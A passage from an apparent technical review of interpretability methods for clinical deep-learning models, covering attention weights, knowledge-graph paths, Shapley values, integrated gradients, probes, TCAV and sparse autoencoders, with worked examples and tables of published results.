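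Earlier layers have usually mixed the items in a record together, so the attention weight on "COPD" may partly reflect other items. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021), a survey, advises against reading attention directly as contribution in medicine. *RETAIN* (2016), an early model for health records, reduces the problem by using two recurrent networks, which process the visits in reverse order, to set the weights while keeping the vectors they multiply simple. A reader can trace each code's share of the result, but not why the networks produced those weights.

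### The 2019 dispute

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain predictions. They tested networks that classify texts, including hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. First, they compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and one on leaving the word out. Those two measures agreed well with each other but only weakly with attention. Second, for each text, they searched for very different weights that would give almost the same prediction. They usually found some, and concluded that the original weights could not be the reason for the prediction.

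Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but objected to the second. A network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with its other layers, but Jain and Wallace inserted new weights by hand, separately for each text, so no actual model had produced them. The search for these weights was also easy, because a film review of 179 words has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. Finding a second explanation also doesn't show that the first is false.

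Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions with attention as different as possible. They also tested whether the attention weights were useful outside the network by giving them to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. The table shows F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) for two tasks on discharge summaries: detecting diabetes, and distinguishing chronic from acute anaemia.

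| Model | Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | Learned | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| Full network | All equal | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Simple model | All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Simple model | Learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Simple model | Full network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Simple model | Second network | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The full network's weights helped the simple model more than weights it learned itself, so they pick out informative words. The second network's weights were much less useful for diabetes, though not for anaemia. The diabetes comparison is a little unfair because it used an extreme version of the second network, whose own F1 score had already fallen to 0.690.

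A milder version supports Jain and Wallace. On diabetes, its predicted probabilities differed from the original's by only 0.015 on average and its F1 score was the same, but its attention was very different, with a divergence of 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. Even ordinary training with another seed produced rather different weights for patients without diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations, and that their own results should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation. Attention has to be faithful to answer the doctor's question. It is encouraging that the weights favour informative words, but this does not establish that a particular prediction depended on those words.

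### Later tests of attention

One way to test a ranking of words, used by Serrano and Smith in 2019, is to delete the words in order and count how many deletions it takes to change the model's decision. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that multiplying each attention weight by its gradient gave a better ranking than the weight alone. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that weight, which the weights in the COPD example don't show.

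Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, trained four attention models to identify diabetes in eight years of Korean health survey data. All four predicted very well. The attention weights were consistent when the model's design allowed for uncertainty in them, but they matched conventional measures of association poorly in every design. This mismatch is limited evidence against using the weights to explain predictions, because a network can ignore a variable strongly associated with diabetes if another variable contains the same information.

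*Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* ranked genes by their attention in a graph-based model and by measures of how much the predictions depended on them. The lowest correlation between the rankings was −0.57, meaning that genes with more attention tended to affect the predictions less. The dataset was modest in size and contained gene activity rather than diagnosis codes, but a clinical graph model could fail in the same way.

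### Attention and subgraphs in MMUGL

*Multi-modal Graph Learning over UMLS Knowledge Graphs* (Burger, Rätsch and Kuznetsova, 2023) describes MMUGL, a model that offers both attention weights and pieces of a knowledge graph as explanations. A graph neural network first computes a vector for each medical concept from its neighbours in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). A transformer then summarises each hospital visit from the diagnoses, the drugs and the concepts in the clinical notes. Finally, a recurrent network combines the visit summaries to predict, for example, heart failure.

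For one visit by a patient with airway disease, the transformer gave high attention to respiratory diagnosis codes and to two findings in the notes: a softened windpipe, mentioned in a radiology report, and surgery where the windpipe divides, mentioned in the discharge summary. Burger and colleagues take this consistency between codes and notes as a sign that the model is interpretable. That is plausible, but the attention weights describe how the transformer summarises a visit, before the recurrent network uses the summary to predict risk.

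Burger and colleagues also ran a deletion test. Performance fell faster when they hid the items with the most attention first than when they hid items at random. This is evidence that the weights matter, but the researchers measured performance on the pretraining task, in which the model reconstructs the codes of a visit. An item can be essential for that task but irrelevant to heart failure. The same test on the predicted risk of heart failure would have answered the doctor's question.

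The graph explanations are less directly related to the prediction, because they explain a concept's embedding instead. For example, 9,932 concepts are within three links of septic shock in the graph. A program called GNNExplainer gives each link a value between 0 and 1, and dropping the links with low values leaves a subgraph of 23 concepts. The values are chosen so that this subgraph reproduces the embedding of septic shock as closely as possible. Since Burger and colleagues do not retrain the graph network for each task, the explanation of septic shock is the same for every patient and outcome.

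It isn't clear that the graph contributed much to predicting heart failure. A version with ordinary learned vectors and no graph had an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.863 for the graph version without clinical notes and 0.872 for the graph version with them. To explain a prediction, GNNExplainer would have to look for the links that preserve one patient's predicted risk.

Attention over a graph can also highlight something true but unhelpful to a doctor. Jain, Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Graph Representations to enhance Intensive Care Time-Series Predictions*, examined a patient whose predicted risk of dying within 24 hours rose sharply at around hour 140. Just before the rise, the concept "palliative care" had particularly high attention. They conclude that the model had learned an appropriate association, but they did not remove the concept to see whether the predicted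 risk fell. Even if it did fall, staff would mostly learn that the prediction reflected their own decision.

### Paths through a knowledge graph

A path such as "obesity → angina" looks more like a medical argument than a list of weights does. *Interpretable Disease Prediction based on Reinforcement Path Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2020) presents a model whose predictions consist of such paths. Its small graph, built from a medical textbook, contains 53 circulatory diseases, five disease categories, seven risk factors and 326 relations. Each path starts at the patient, moves to one of their current conditions, and then either follows a link to another condition or stays where it is.

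At each step, a neural network called the policy assigns a probability to every available move. Its inputs are the current position, the previous step and the patient's other data, such as laboratory results. Sun and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The reward is 1 if the walk ends at a disease the patient later has, 0 if it ends at any other disease, and −1 if it ends anywhere else.

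The score for a disease is the total probability of all the paths that end there. Suppose the policy moves from a patient to hypertension with probability 0.6 and to diabetes with probability 0.4. It then moves to heart failure with probability 0.3 from hypertension and 0.2 from diabetes. The score for heart failure is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26, of which 0.18 comes through hypertension. A walk ends in only one place, so a patient's scores for all diseases add up to at most 1. They are therefore not ordinary risks, which would add up to almost 4 on average, because patients in the main dataset had almost four of the diseases each at their next admission.

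Accuracy did not suffer. On the main dataset, the average AUROC was 0.739, against 0.738 for logistic regression and 0.743 for a standard neural network. (The abstract gives the path model 0.743 as well, which does not match the results table.)

These paths determine the output. If none led to heart failure, its score would be 0, whatever the laboratory results. This makes them more faithful than a path found after the prediction, which may have played no part in it. But they show only part of the computation. For one man with hypertension, diabetes, anaemia and obesity, the model predicted a path from obesity to angina. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may be able to pick out the real cause from several candidates. The graph allowed that step, but the policy set its probability, and the policy is an opaque neural network with access to the patient's other data. A high potassium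 level, for example, could have been the deciding factor without appearing in the path.

The paths are also short. The model worked best with two steps, and the first only goes from the patient to a condition they already have. Several of the man's most likely paths stayed at that condition, so the model was predicting hypertension for someone who already had it.

The evidence that doctors can rely on the paths is a review by a clinical collaborator, who endorsed them as interpretable and reliable. The same collaborator had approved the graph, and every link in it came from a textbook, so even a path chosen by a random policy would look medically reasonable. The endorsement therefore shows only that the paths are plausible. In a fairer test, doctors who had not worked on the graph would try to tell the model's paths from random ones drawn from it. This would still test whether the paths make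 medical sense, not whether they reflect what drove the model's predictions.

Some systems let the user test an explanation. *Marrying Medical Domain Knowledge With Deep Learning on Electronic Health Records* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2020) describes DG-Viz, which displays how much each code contributed to a predicted risk of heart failure and how much of that contribution came from the code's neighbours in a knowledge graph. A doctor can also delete a code or add a drug and see the new risk beside the old one. DG-Viz gets the new risk by running the model again, so the comparison shows how the change affects the model's prediction, but not how the drug would affect the patient.

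### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Attribution methods make such comparisons systematically. Shapley values, from game theory, compare the output with and without each input, in every possible combination with the others. In the notation of Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

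Here F is the set of all inputs, the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and f(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. The result is the average change in the output when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

In the earlier bleeding example, the model's score is −4 for a patient on neither drug, −3 for a patient on only one, and 1 for a patient on both. If drug A is added first, it raises the score by 1, from −4 to −3. If it is added second, it raises the score by 4, from −3 to 1. Its Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 2.5. Drug B also gets 2.5, so together the two drugs account for the whole rise of 5.

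With 20 codes there are over a million subsets, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate the values from a sample. Integrated gradients avoids subsets. It moves all the inputs gradually from a reference point x⁰, the baseline, to their actual values x, and adds up each input's effect along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output. The bleeding score was s = −4 + x₁ + x₂ + 3 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). As both inputs rise together from 0 (no drugs) to 1, the gradient for drug A is 1 until they reach 0.5, and 4 after that. Its average is again 2.5, and the two drugs' attribution scores also add up to 5.

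Shapley values and integrated gradients do not always agree. Replacing the last term with 3x₁x₂² leaves every possible patient's score unchanged, because each drug is either present (1) or absent (0). The Shapley values are still 2.5 each, but integrated gradients now gives 2 to drug A and 3 to drug B, because it also depends on how the model behaves for input values between 0 and 1.

### Leaving a code out

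Both methods need a baseline value to represent the absence of an input, and the choice of baseline can change the result. If a model adds 0.05 to the score for each year of age, a 58-year-old patient's age gets an attribution of 2.9 with a baseline of 0 years and 0.15 with a baseline of 55.

The same problem arises when diagnosis codes are embedded, even though the codes themselves have a natural 0. In the lung cancer models of John and colleagues, a zero vector is the centre of the Poincaré ball, so the network may treat it as a very broad diagnosis rather than a missing one. The ResNet also averages a patient's diagnoses. If two diagnoses have the values 2 and 4 in some coordinate, the average is 3. Deleting the second diagnosis lowers the average to 2, but replacing it with zero lowers it to 1, which is twice the change.

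Attribution methods can also give credit to a test result that nobody measured, if a program filled in the missing value. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) measures this credit but cannot separate it from credit for the test being missing, which may itself be informative.

When codes are correlated, attribution scores also depend on how the method handles a removed code. Suppose two codes always occur together, and three models use the scores 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂. The three models agree on every real patient. If the method removes one code and leaves the other, the attributions are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). These match each model's formula, but the method has to test the models on patients with only one of the codes, and no such patients exist. If the method instead infers the missing code from the one that remains, all three models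 get (1, 1), so the first two each have credit assigned to a code they ignore. The same program may offer both options, and a doctor who sees the resulting chart would not know which one the developer chose.

Removing codes can also create unrealistic records. A record with insulin prescriptions and high blood sugar but no diabetes diagnosis is possible, since doctors often leave diagnoses out. A record with several visits to adjust an insulin dose but no insulin prescription is much less realistic, and a network's response to it may have little to do with its response to real records. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which requires attribution scores to predict the effect of changing the input and limits those changes to kinds that were included in training. A clinical developer could meet the second condition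 by deleting random codes from records during training.

### Deletion tests and disagreement

Fan and colleagues tested six attribution methods on MIMIC-IV, using three networks to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They measured how far the predicted probability fell when they deleted the inputs a method ranked as important (comprehensiveness), and how far it fell when they deleted the unimportant ones (sufficiency). A good method has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. They combined the two as comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), so falls of 0.40 and 0.05 would give 0.38.

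The comparison included a method that highlights inputs at random, as a sanity check. For each method, the table shows how many combinations of network and task it did better on than random highlighting, and how many it did better on than integrated gradients. Gradient-weighted attention works only on the two networks with attention layers, so its counts are out of six.

| Method | Beat random highlighting | Beat integrated gradients |
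|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

LIME, one of the most widely used methods, fits a simple linear model to altered copies of the record. It was less faithful than chance in a third of the cases. DeepLIFT, a faster method related to integrated gradients, did no better. GIM adjusts the gradients for attention layers in language models. Explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would take an estimated 64 hours with LIME and 300 hours with SHAP.

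The first row partly settles the dispute over attention. Gradient-weighted attention did best overall and was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. But it multiplies attention by gradients, as Serrano and Smith's better ranking did, and Fan and colleagues did not test attention weights alone. Their comparison also relies on deleting parts of records, so its reliability depends on how well the networks handle incomplete records.

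In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest rank correlation between SHAP, LIME and permutation importance was 0.11. Some disagreement is reasonable, because permutation importance measures a different quantity from the other two: how much accuracy falls when a program shuffles one input across patients. But a developer who reports only one of the three gives doctors incomplete information. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, by contrast, SHAP and LIME agreed on the top three inputs, which were how well the heart pumps, diabetes and age. This agreement is reassuring but does not prove that either method is right, because both alter inputs and can share the same errors.

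Attribution scores that add up correctly are not good evidence of which inputs drove a prediction either. *Explainability in action* reports perfect fidelity for SHAP on tree-based models, and notes that this follows from how the method works. A more useful check is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and recalculate the attributions. If the attributions hardly change, they cannot reflect what the network learned.

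### What no set of scores can show

Even perfectly calculated attribution scores can fail to show how a model combines its inputs. The bleeding model gives each drug a Shapley value of 2.5 for a patient on both. A model with no interaction, s = −4 + 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂, gives the same values. If the patient stops one drug, the first model predicts a risk of 4.7% and the second predicts 18%. A doctor cannot tell from the scores which prediction would follow. Ten codes have 1,024 possible combinations, and ten scores cannot describe how a network treats them all.

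The limit applies even to a single input. Suppose a model uses only blood pressure, and its score is −3 at the baseline of 120 and −2 at the patient's value of 160. Any method whose attributions must add up to the change in score assigns +1 to blood pressure. But the model's score at 150 could be −2.5 or −1, so a small reduction in blood pressure could lower the predicted risk or raise it. The attribution is +1 in both cases, so the doctor has to run the model at 150 to find out which is true.

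### Grouping codes with a taxonomy

One of these problems is that the evidence is often spread over many similar codes, and a taxonomy can help by grouping them. Suppose a record contains two codes for COPD, and the model adds 2 to the score if at least one is present. Deleting one code doesn't change the score, so each appears to have no effect, but deleting both lowers it by 2. The Shapley values are 1 each, which also add up to 2. With either method, grouping the codes gives the doctor one score for a condition they recognise instead of several scores for administrative variants of it.

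Adding up the scores of a group of codes can give a different result from deleting the codes together as a single input when the group interacts with an input outside it. If a model adds 1 only when codes A, B and C are all present, each code has a Shapley value of 1/3, so A and B total 2/3. Treating A and B as a single input gives them a Shapley value of 1/2, so developers should say which method they used.

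Lee, Sood and Craven (2018), in *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, turned joint deletion into a statistical test. In their example, acute oesophagitis and reflux oesophagitis belong to the group "oesophagitis", which is one of 28 descendants of "diseases of the oesophagus". The program erases every code in a group from the records of patients who were not in the training data and measures whether the model's errors increase. It tests the smaller groups inside a group only if the larger one matters, and it corrects for the number of tests, which could reach 8,740 in their model of asthma attacks. This identifies the most specific level at which the test can detect an effect. The results describe the model across all patients, but erasing a group from one patient's record would show its effect on that patient's prediction.

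Lee and colleagues also test whether two inputs, which can be single codes or whole groups, interact. They compare the effect of deleting both inputs at once with the sum of the effects of deleting each alone. In the bleeding model, deleting either drug from the record of a patient on both lowers the score by 4, for a sum of 8, but deleting both lowers it by only 5. The difference is evidence of an interaction that was not visible in the Shapley values.

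Grouping attributions by taxonomy does not require a knowledge-graph-informed representation. A developer can do the same for a model with random embeddings or one-hot codes, because the taxonomy is used only to explain the prediction.

Grouping introduces other distortions. SNOMED CT places tobacco dependence far from COPD, so evidence about a patient's smoking would be split between groups. Digestive haemorrhage has two parents in the hierarchy, and counting it under both would make the group scores add up to more than the prediction. Lee and colleagues' procedure needs a tree, so the developer would have to choose one parent.

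Opposite effects can also cancel out when scores are summed by group. Suppose a model of death from pneumonia adds 0.8 to a patient's risk score for COPD and subtracts 0.8 for asthma. The total for "respiratory disease" would be 0, and a doctor who saw only the group totals would miss that the model treats asthma as protective, the dangerous pattern that Caruana and colleagues found.

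## Can the concepts inside the network be found and tested?

Attribution scores divide a prediction among the entries in a patient's record, and a taxonomy can sort those entries into familiar groups, but neither shows whether the network itself forms such groups. A network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and a pattern in them may correspond to a concept such as "chronic lung disease". Researchers can search for a chosen concept, or they can use a program to extract recurring patterns and name them afterwards. To test whether the prediction depends on a pattern, they have to change the pattern and measure the effect on the predicted risk, because a pattern can be present without influencing the prediction.

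### Probes and their controls

A probe is a simple model that predicts a chosen property from a network's activations. To find out whether a lung cancer network represents chronic lung disease, a developer could run it on several thousand records and save each patient's activations from one layer. The developer would then fit a logistic regression to predict which patients have a chronic lung disease from these activations alone. High accuracy on other patients would suggest that the layer contains this information.

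A flexible probe can also score well by memorising which label goes with which input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task, in which the same kind of probe has to learn random labels. In a clinical version, each diagnosis code would get a random label of yes or no. The comparison gives the probe's selectivity:

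selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe scores 90% on the real property and 55% on the random labels, its selectivity is 35 percentage points. If it scores 85% on the random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that in that case nobody can tell whether the probe relied on the property or on something irrelevant. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as more complex probes and were more selective, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe.

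Random labels are an imperfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probe identified parts of speech with 94% accuracy but also learned random labels for words with 74% accuracy. Its selectivity, the gap between those two accuracies, was the lowest of the probes compared, yet it ranked as the most selective in other tests in the same paper. One likely reason is that the activations identify each word, so a probe can learn which random label goes with it. Activations in a clinical network may identify individual codes in the same way.

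Other controls target a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, the property being probed depended partly on how far a model had got in its reasoning. The researchers shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, so that a control probe could learn only the effect of position. Probes for chronic lung disease face a similar problem, because people who have it tend to be older and to have longer records. A developer could shuffle the disease labels among patients of similar age with similar numbers of codes. If the probe did no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, it would have detected only age and record length.

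### Using a taxonomy to choose the concepts

A taxonomy makes it easy to label patients for a probe. For example, SNOMED CT places COPD under "chronic disease of respiratory system", so a patient counts as positive for that concept if their record contains COPD or any other code under that category. The developer can test broader or narrower concepts by moving up or down the hierarchy, without asking clinicians to label patients.

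In a harder test, the developer could train the probe on patients with COPD and several other chronic lung diseases, then test it on patients whose only lung disease has a code that was left out of training. Success would suggest that the network treats these diseases alike and doesn't just have a separate signal for each. As a control, the developer could repeat the test with the same number of randomly chosen codes that are equally common. A probe trained on some of these codes should fail on the rest.

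In a network with taxonomy-derived embeddings, the test can succeed simply because codes in the same category already have similar input vectors. The developer should therefore apply the same probe to the input vectors and to the activations of a second network trained with shuffled vectors. If the probe works no better on later layers than on the input, its success is not evidence of what the network learned.

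A probe can accurately detect a concept that plays no part in the prediction. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the network computes its lung cancer score as s = 2a₁. If a₂ is 1 for everyone with a chronic lung disease and 0 for everyone else, a probe can identify these patients perfectly. But changing a₂ would not change anyone's predicted risk, because the score depends only on a₁. Information like this can remain in a layer because it was present in the input or because a different output depends on it.

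### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) that measures whether a prediction is sensitive to a concept. The analyst collects examples with the concept and examples without it, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The vector **v** at right angles to the classifier's boundary, with its length set to 1, is the concept activation vector. The sensitivity for an input x is the directional derivative

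S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · **v**

where f(x) is the vector of activations and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score. S(x) measures how fast the score rises as the activations move a small distance in the direction of the concept.

In the example above, the gradient of s = 2a₁ is (2, 0). If the concept vector is (0, 1), then S = 0, and TCAV correctly shows that the score does not depend on the concept. If the vector is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2, so moving the activations by 0.1 in that direction raises the score by 0.12. The result depends on the classifier's concept vector. If people with chronic lung disease also tend to have a high a₁ because they smoke, the classifier's vector may tilt towards a₁, and an unused concept will look influential. Comparing smokers who have lung disease with smokers who don't would reduce this risk.

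The TCAV score is the share of inputs in a class for which S(x) is positive. If S(x) is positive for 80 out of 100 patients with lung cancer, the score is 0.8. The score ignores the size of S(x), so a tiny positive effect in every patient gives a score of 1. Even a random set of examples produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random comparison examples. They accept a concept only if the resulting scores differ significantly from 0.5.

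### Testing concepts in a kidney injury model

Mincu, Baur and colleagues adapted TCAV to health records in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (2020). They first tested it on artificial data with two concepts, each determining a different label. A single network learned to predict both labels, and its activations contained both concepts, but its prediction of the second label was sensitive only to the second concept. This is good evidence that the method can distinguish a concept that affects an output from one that is merely present, at least when the concepts are simple and unrelated.

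They then examined a recurrent network that used hourly data from MIMIC-III to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, with an AUROC of 0.798. They defined each concept by rules, such as whether a patient had received a certain type of drug. To limit other differences, they matched patients with and without the concept on features such as age, length of stay and death in hospital.

The researchers tested kidney injury itself as a sanity check, and the predictions were clearly sensitive to it. The predictions were also sensitive to antibiotic treatment, which the researchers used as a sign of infection. The classifiers that supplied the antibiotics vectors did better than chance, but their accuracy was only 61% to 65%, depending on the layer, so these vectors are rough estimates.

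The other two results are harder to interpret. Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), such as ibuprofen, can damage the kidneys. Mincu and colleagues compared patients who had kidney injury after taking an NSAID with patients who had it without an NSAID. The activations differed between the groups, but the concept had only a small effect on the predictions. Either the network made little use of the difference or the vector did not represent it well. No classifier for sex did significantly better than chance. Mincu and colleagues point out that the network could still rely on sex, since the classifiers may have failed because the patients were too varied or the chosen period was wrong.

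A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a concept. Positive results can also be unreliable, because an analyst can keep changing the examples until the expected concept appears. Choosing the concepts from a taxonomy before looking at the results would help prevent that.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and TCAV find only concepts that somebody thought to test. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, used a common type with this encoder and decoder:

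**z** = TopK(W_enc **h** + **b**_enc, K)

**ĥ** = W_dec **z** + **b**_dec

Here **h** is the 384-number activation vector for one event in a patient's record. The encoder turns it into 3,072 scores, one for each feature. TopK keeps the K = 16 largest scores and sets the rest to 0. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its score and adds the results to get **ĥ**, an approximation of **h**. Training reduces the squared error ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖².

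As a small example, suppose **h** is (1.9, 1.1), there are four features, and K = 2. If the encoder's scores are 0.2, 1.5, 0.1 and 0.9, TopK keeps 1.5 and 0.9. Suppose also that the directions of those two features are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and that **b**_dec is zero. The decoder then gives 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.9 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 1.2), and the squared error is 0.02.

This objective does not refer to medicine or to a patient's risk. Researchers name a feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it.

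### From single codes to mixtures

Sainsbury and colleagues applied SAEs to FlatASCEND, a 14.5-million-parameter transformer trained to predict the next event in a health record. Each event is a single code, such as a high troponin result or a dose of warfarin. They trained a separate SAE at each of ten points in the network. The table compares features at the input with those at layer 6, using outpatient data from the INSPECT dataset.

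| | Input | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that respond to only one code | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of codes per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one broad category | 85.3% | 4.4% |

Sainsbury and colleagues describe the features at layer 6 as clinical concepts, and some fit that description. One responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination typical of sedated patients on ventilators. Another responds mainly to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, but also to a high white blood cell count and electrolyte replacement. The researchers chose these examples from features that were concentrated in one category, so they are probably easier to interpret than average. At layer 6, 92.2% of features drew more than half of their activity from one category, but the categories are as broad as "laboratory tests" and "drugs". A feature that responds to a mixture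 of 30 laboratory results can therefore meet this standard without matching anything a doctor would recognise.

### Features that change between runs

The features also depend on the random seed. When Sainsbury and colleagues trained the SAEs with three seeds, only 21% of the features at layer 6 had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.7) in every run, compared with 42% at the input. The features were therefore less reproducible in the layers where they combined many codes, which are the most interesting layers for finding concepts. Sainsbury and colleagues advise readers to treat individual features as illustrations.

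In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan and Qiu (2026) trained 450 SAEs on six networks that process electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. On ECGs from MIMIC-IV, matched features from different seeds had average cosine similarities of only 0.29 to 0.38, depending on the network, but the spaces spanned by each run's most active features had an overlap of 0.70 to 0.78. This suggests that different runs cover much of the same space but divide it up differently. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because 256 random directions span a third of a 768-dimensional space. Even so, a claim about a group of features is likely to be more reproducible than a claim about a single feature.

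Duan and Qiu also measured how well single features tracked 49 ECG measurements, such as heart rate, in patients whose data had not been used to choose the features. The average correlation was between 0.27 and 0.35 for the six networks. At the one dictionary size compared, it was 0.03 to 0.09 higher for learned features than for features from random dictionaries. The learned features therefore contain some clinical information, but less than a list of well-chosen examples might suggest. The network whose activations the SAEs reconstructed best had the second-lowest correlation with the clinical measurements, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee interpretable features.

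### What the sparse version leaves out

To test how much useful information the SAE features at layer 6 retained, Sainsbury and colleagues trained logistic regressions to predict death from three inputs: those features, the original ("dense") activations, and counts of the codes in each record. The table gives the AUROC.

| Data | SAE features | Dense activations | Code counts |
|---|---|---|---|
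| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| MIMIC-IV, whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |

On MIMIC-IV at 48 hours, the SAE features did worse than counting codes, which requires no neural network. They also did worse at predicting death within three years on INSPECT, although there were only 41 deaths. On eICU, they lost very little. The SAE features did best when computed from the whole hospital stay, but that record includes events, such as a move to comfort care, that reveal the patient is about to die.

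TopK keeps only the strongest features and evidently discards some useful information. On the full INSPECT records, the dense activations explained 67% of the variation in length of stay, while the SAE features explained only 13%. An explanation that uses only the SAE features can therefore leave out part of the basis for a prediction, even if each feature has an accurate name.

The loss in performance varies between models. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) recovered up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance with ten features. A short list of features can therefore sometimes preserve most of a model's performance.

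### Checking features against later disease

Another way to validate a feature is to see whether it predicts disease in new patients. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) extracted 4,285 SAE features from models of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. They tested each feature against 141 diseases that patients developed one to four years later. After a strict correction for 604,185 comparisons, they found 4,463 significant associations, involving 397 features.

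Holland and colleagues then froze the SAEs and applied them to other patients. They found that 69.3% of the associations held in a separate group from the original site and 74.3% held at a second site. A third site lacked enough laboratory data, but 54.7% of the associations from scans and reports held there. A feature for cirrhosis and enlarged veins was associated with later liver cancer at all three sites, as doctors would expect.

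This is much stronger clinical evidence than a plausible name, but it only concerns whether the same dictionary works on new patients. A new training run might produce a different dictionary. The evidence also links a feature to a disease, whereas explaining a prediction requires linking the feature to the network's output, because a network could contain an excellent marker of liver cancer and never use it to predict the disease.

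### A dictionary of clinical patterns over time

Intensive care data consist mostly of measurements that change from hour to hour, and a feature for a single moment may miss a developing illness. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* proposes TI-SAE, which builds time into the dictionary. Each of its 1,280 patterns combines a few of about 135 clinical variables with up to four time windows, or "islands". The weight of a window at hour t is

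g(t) = exp(−(t − μ)²/2σ²)

where μ is the centre of the window and σ is its width. With a centre at hour 30 and a width of 4 hours, the weight is 1 at hour 30, 0.61 at hour 34 and 0.01 at hour 42. A pattern might combine low blood pressure, a drug that raises it and high lactate during one such window.

TI-SAE first learns to reconstruct the activations of a frozen network. A second model, the selector, then learns which patterns matter for each patient. Training rewards the selector when the selected patterns alone give nearly the network's original score, and when removing them moves the score away from the network's prediction.

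The researchers tested TI-SAE on five networks with deletion tests, in which they replaced the events ranked most important with the patient's nearest other values for the same variables. The table shows the average change in the prediction, where a larger change is better. TSR, which refines gradient-based attribution scores, was the best of the other methods on all five networks.

| Network | TI-SAE | TSR | Random ranking |
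|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with binned values | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| The same, with pretraining | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.006 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.007 |

TI-SAE did best on four networks but failed badly on STraTS. The researchers attribute the failure to the way STraTS averages information, which blurs the differences between variables that TI-SAE needs. On the other four, TI-SAE had an advantage because its selector's training closely resembles the test. That doesn't fully explain its results, since a selector trained the same way without the dictionary scored only 0.038.

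The researchers also set patterns in the representation to 0. Removing patterns in order of importance made the predictions steadily worse, and worsened them more than removing patterns in random order. This is direct evidence that the predictions depend on the dictionary's patterns as a group. When the researchers retrained everything, matched patterns had an average cosine similarity of 0.72.

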